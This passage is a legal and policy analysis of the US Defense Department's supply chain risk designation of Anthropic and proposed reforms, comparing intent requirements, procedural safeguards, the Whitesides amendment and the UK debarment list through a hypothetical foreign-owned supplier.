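The main difficulty is deciding which restrictions should count, because nearly every software license forbids something. CCIA also objected that this approach does not require hostile intent. Supporters could limit the rule to restrictions that block something the military needs, but the Department would decide what those needs are. The argument about accountability does not fully justify the rule either, because officials can keep control of military decisions by replacing a restrictive product, without finding that its maker is dangerous.

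### Requiring hostile intent or foreign control

Critics of the ruling do not want the government to treat contract disputes as security risks. In March, NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* quoted a trade group that said such disputes "should be resolved through continued negotiation between the parties". Industry Trade Associations told the appeals court that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) does not let the Department designate a company as a security risk over commercial terms.

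The D.C. Circuit also listed the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, former service secretaries and 149 former judges among Anthropic's supporters. They opposed this designation, but they may not all support the same change in the law.

The best argument for an intent requirement is that it keeps the warning useful. When the government calls a product a supply chain risk, other buyers should be able to conclude that someone might use the product against them. If the government also applies the label to companies that bargain hard, a hospital or a bank learns much less from the label.

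But officials rarely have proof of a supplier's hostile intent before the damage is done. Requiring that proof could also protect a careless supplier, such as one that lets a foreign intelligence service into its updates. Congress could avoid this by making the test whether anyone with hostile intent might exploit the product, whatever the supplier wants. Foreign control would be a separate ground for blacklisting, since a well-meaning company may still have to obey a hostile government.

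If a contractor builds a model with openly stated restrictions into a larger product, even a careful version of the proposal would leave officials to remove the model with ordinary purchasing tools, which can be slow.

### Notice, an independent assessment and prompt review

Some of the same critics would accept a power over domestic companies if officials used it carefully. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said in a statement published by Jones that officials must use a designation "with discretion and proper procedure" and not as punishment for a disagreement. Industry Trade Associations likewise argued that the Department had skipped steps Congress required, and also that the law did not cover the dispute.

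With this approach, judges and legislators don't have to agree on what counts as disloyalty. It also catches factual mistakes early, such as the Department's first claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation.

However, Section 4713 already includes most of these steps, and its exception for urgent cases let the Department act before hearing from Anthropic. Repeating the steps in a new law would change little unless Congress also narrowed the exception or told judges to cancel an exclusion when an agency wrongly claims urgency.

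Requiring an independent risk assessment would be a bigger change. Emil Michael wrote the risk memorandum on Anthropic while he was negotiating with the company. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which already reviews suppliers for government-wide orders, could assess the risk instead. Its members come from several agencies, but they all work for the president, who had already denounced Anthropic in public.

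Quick court review is also hard to guarantee. Even on a fast schedule, the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on Anthropic's petition. A judge could suspend an exclusion sooner, but would then have to predict the security risk with little time to study the evidence.

### What has happened to suppliers so far

Industry Trade Associations predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. There is evidence that the work became more burdensome. The Department's removal order gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied, and allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The associations said contracting officers were demanding action within days or weeks, and that some members would need at least six months to replace Claude.

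The associations did not name a company that had left defense work, and they had an interest in predicting that some would. Business groups often make this argument. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warned that proposed limits on stock buybacks could also force companies out of the defense industry. Google, OpenAI and xAI were competing to replace Claude. The evidence so far shows higher costs, but does not show companies leaving in large numbers.

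Another prediction is that developers will drop their safety restrictions. Nada Sanders, the supply chain professor, told Northeastern Global News that companies might hesitate to develop ethical guardrails if these could lose them government business. OpenAI's signing with the Department within hours of Anthropic's refusal seems to fit this prediction. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon called the deal "sloppy" and said he was working to revise it.

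The effect of the designation is also hard to separate from that of Hegseth's January order to put an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts. A developer that accepted the clause may have wanted the contract and given little thought to what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic kept both restrictions and went to court.

Law360's suggestion that contractors might keep their disputes quieter is hard to test because private disputes are hard to count. The D.C. Circuit's list of Anthropic's supporters names trade associations and individual employees of OpenAI and Google but no large technology company. This is only weak evidence of fear, because companies often prefer to speak through associations.

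News reports in April and June described growing revenue at Anthropic. Usama Fayyad, who oversees AI and data strategy at Northeastern, had said early on that the designation could cause a "huge cratering" of its business with other companies. That prediction looks wrong, although the March injunction may have prevented some losses.

There is less evidence about what the Department gained, because it has not published a comparison of Claude with its replacements. A supplier can accept every contract term and still deliver a model that refuses some tasks or makes mistakes.

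### What Congress has proposed

In March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, made the first attempt to stop such designations by proposing an amendment to the Defense Production Act. It would have forbidden agencies to blacklist companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee quickly rejected it, 16 to 25 (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026). The wording fits Anthropic's surveillance restriction well, but fits its weapons restriction only if an autonomous weapon might harm Americans.

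Representative George Whitesides of California drafted a more detailed amendment to Section 3252. The House Armed Services Committee (2026) included it in a package of amendments for its June 4 meeting on H.R. 8800, the House version of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. Committees usually adopt such packages by voice vote, but this practice does not show that the provision was in the bill the House later passed.

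The Whitesides amendment combines a limit on reasons with a stricter procedure. Officials could not exclude a domestic supplier, "directly or indirectly", for refusing to waive or renegotiate a contract right or for turning down terms that a federal official proposed. They would have to:

- obtain a written recommendation that includes the views of the agency's chief acquisition officer
- record the evidence for the exclusion, the alternatives they considered and why those would not work
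- warn the supplier, give it an unclassified summary of the reasons and allow 30 days for a response
- assure Congress that they were not acting for a forbidden reason.

Officials could exclude a supplier without advance notice if the agency head found an "imminent national security threat", a stricter standard than the "urgent national security interest" in Section 4713. They would then have three days to notify the supplier and explain the decision to Congress. Even in an emergency, they could not exclude a supplier over contract terms.

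Under the amendment, an official could still claim to fear sabotage when the real complaint was that a company had refused a contract term, although the words "directly or indirectly" would help a court examine the real reason. The amendment would also widen Section 3252 by letting officials use it to terminate existing contracts. Most importantly, it does not change Section 4713, the law that now keeps Anthropic out of defense work, so the Department could avoid the new limits by using that law instead.

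By contrast, an amendment in the same package by Representative Elise Stefanik of New York would tighten scrutiny of foreign firms. It would require officials to refer companies on the list of Chinese military companies to the Federal Acquisition Security Council for possible government-wide exclusion.

The House passed H.R. 8800 on July 22, the date of the Speaker of the House's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The vote was 216 to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*), mainly along party lines (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). In early October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that the House and Senate were reconciling their versions. On October 15, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,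 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's text, S. 4784, so Congress had not agreed on a final act by then.

Both versions also contain a provision that could give the Department more control over what it buys without excluding any company. The Chamber, which opposes the provision, says that the government would by default receive broad rights to use the technical data that contractors deliver, and that a contractor seeking tighter limits would need clear and convincing evidence that it was entitled to them. The Chamber supports another provision, in the House bill, that would create a mediation body and an ombudsman for intellectual property disputes. Neither provision was written for Anthropic's dispute, and it is unclear how far the data rights would extend to a commercial AI model. Still, mediation is closer than a security designation to what the trade associations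 want.

### The British debarment list

The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, lets public bodies exclude any supplier, British or foreign, that poses a threat to national security. The act does not define such a threat or require hostile intent, so its wording is in some ways broader than either American law.

A public body can exclude a supplier from a single competition, but must first give it a reasonable opportunity to respond. Bodies outside central government, such as local councils, also need a minister's agreement to exclude a supplier on national security grounds. If the problem is a subcontractor, the bidder gets a chance to replace it before losing the contract.

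A minister can also investigate a supplier and put it on a public debarment list. Depending on the listing, public bodies either must exclude the supplier from the kinds of contract the minister specifies or can each decide whether to do so.

The supplier learns of the investigation and can respond during it. If the minister decides to list the supplier, the government must tell it and then wait eight working days, during which the supplier can ask a court to suspend the decision. The supplier also has 30 days to appeal, but only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law. Courts can hear secret evidence in closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the supplier's interests but may not discuss that evidence with it.

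A British supplier therefore has a chance to go to a judge before the listing takes effect, which neither American law guarantees. But the appeal is fairly narrow, and a judge who could correct only legal mistakes might well accept a minister's prediction about a future AI model, much as the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's. A ministry can also exempt a sensitive contract from the act for national security reasons, and the supplier then loses these protections.

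### Two suppliers under each rule

Suppose Velder, a company in Ohio owned by a Chinese state-backed group, sells the Department a model for searching documents. Velder accepts every contract term, including one that allows any lawful use, and nobody has caught it doing anything wrong. The table compares its position with Anthropic's.

| Rule | Anthropic | Velder |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude any supplier that reserves control over lawful uses | Excluded for its two restrictions | Not excluded under this rule, because it reserves nothing |
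| Require hostile intent or foreign control | Not excluded without evidence of planned sabotage, though the Department can stop buying from it | Excluded because of its owner |
| Require notice, an independent assessment and prompt review | Depends on whether the assessor finds a risk beyond the refusal | Probably excluded after a month, or at once in an emergency |
| Whitesides amendment | Protected under Section 3252, but not under Section 4713 | Can be excluded for its ownership, perhaps only after notice |
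| UK debarment list | Possibly listed, after a warning and a chance to go to court | Probably listed, with the same warning |

The first two rules produce opposite results. A rule about reserved control would not cover a supplier like Velder that plans to obey a foreign government, because such a supplier has every reason to accept the Department's terms. Supporters of that rule would surely want to exclude Velder too, but they would need a separate reason. A rule about intent or foreign control would cover Velder and leave the Department to deal with Anthropic's restrictions through its contracts.

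Anthropic might still have lost with better procedure alone, since Hegseth rejected its response in June. An assessor outside the negotiations might have made more difference than the notice, because the assessor would have had to explain why an open refusal made secret tampering likely. Velder would be easier to assess, since its owner's ties to the Chinese state would themselves be evidence, but giving it a month's notice would be riskier because it could use the time to hide those ties or remove data.

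The Whitesides amendment might protect Velder more than its drafters intended. It uses the Defense Production Act's definition of a domestic source, which depends mainly on where a company does its work rather than who owns it. Velder does its work in Ohio, so it could claim the 30 days' notice. Officials could still exclude it afterward, because the amendment does not forbid excluding a company for foreign ownership.

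If Congress applied the same limits to Section 4713, the result for Anthropic would probably change. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Under the new limits, that finding would count against the Department, which would have to show that it feared sabotage for some other reason.
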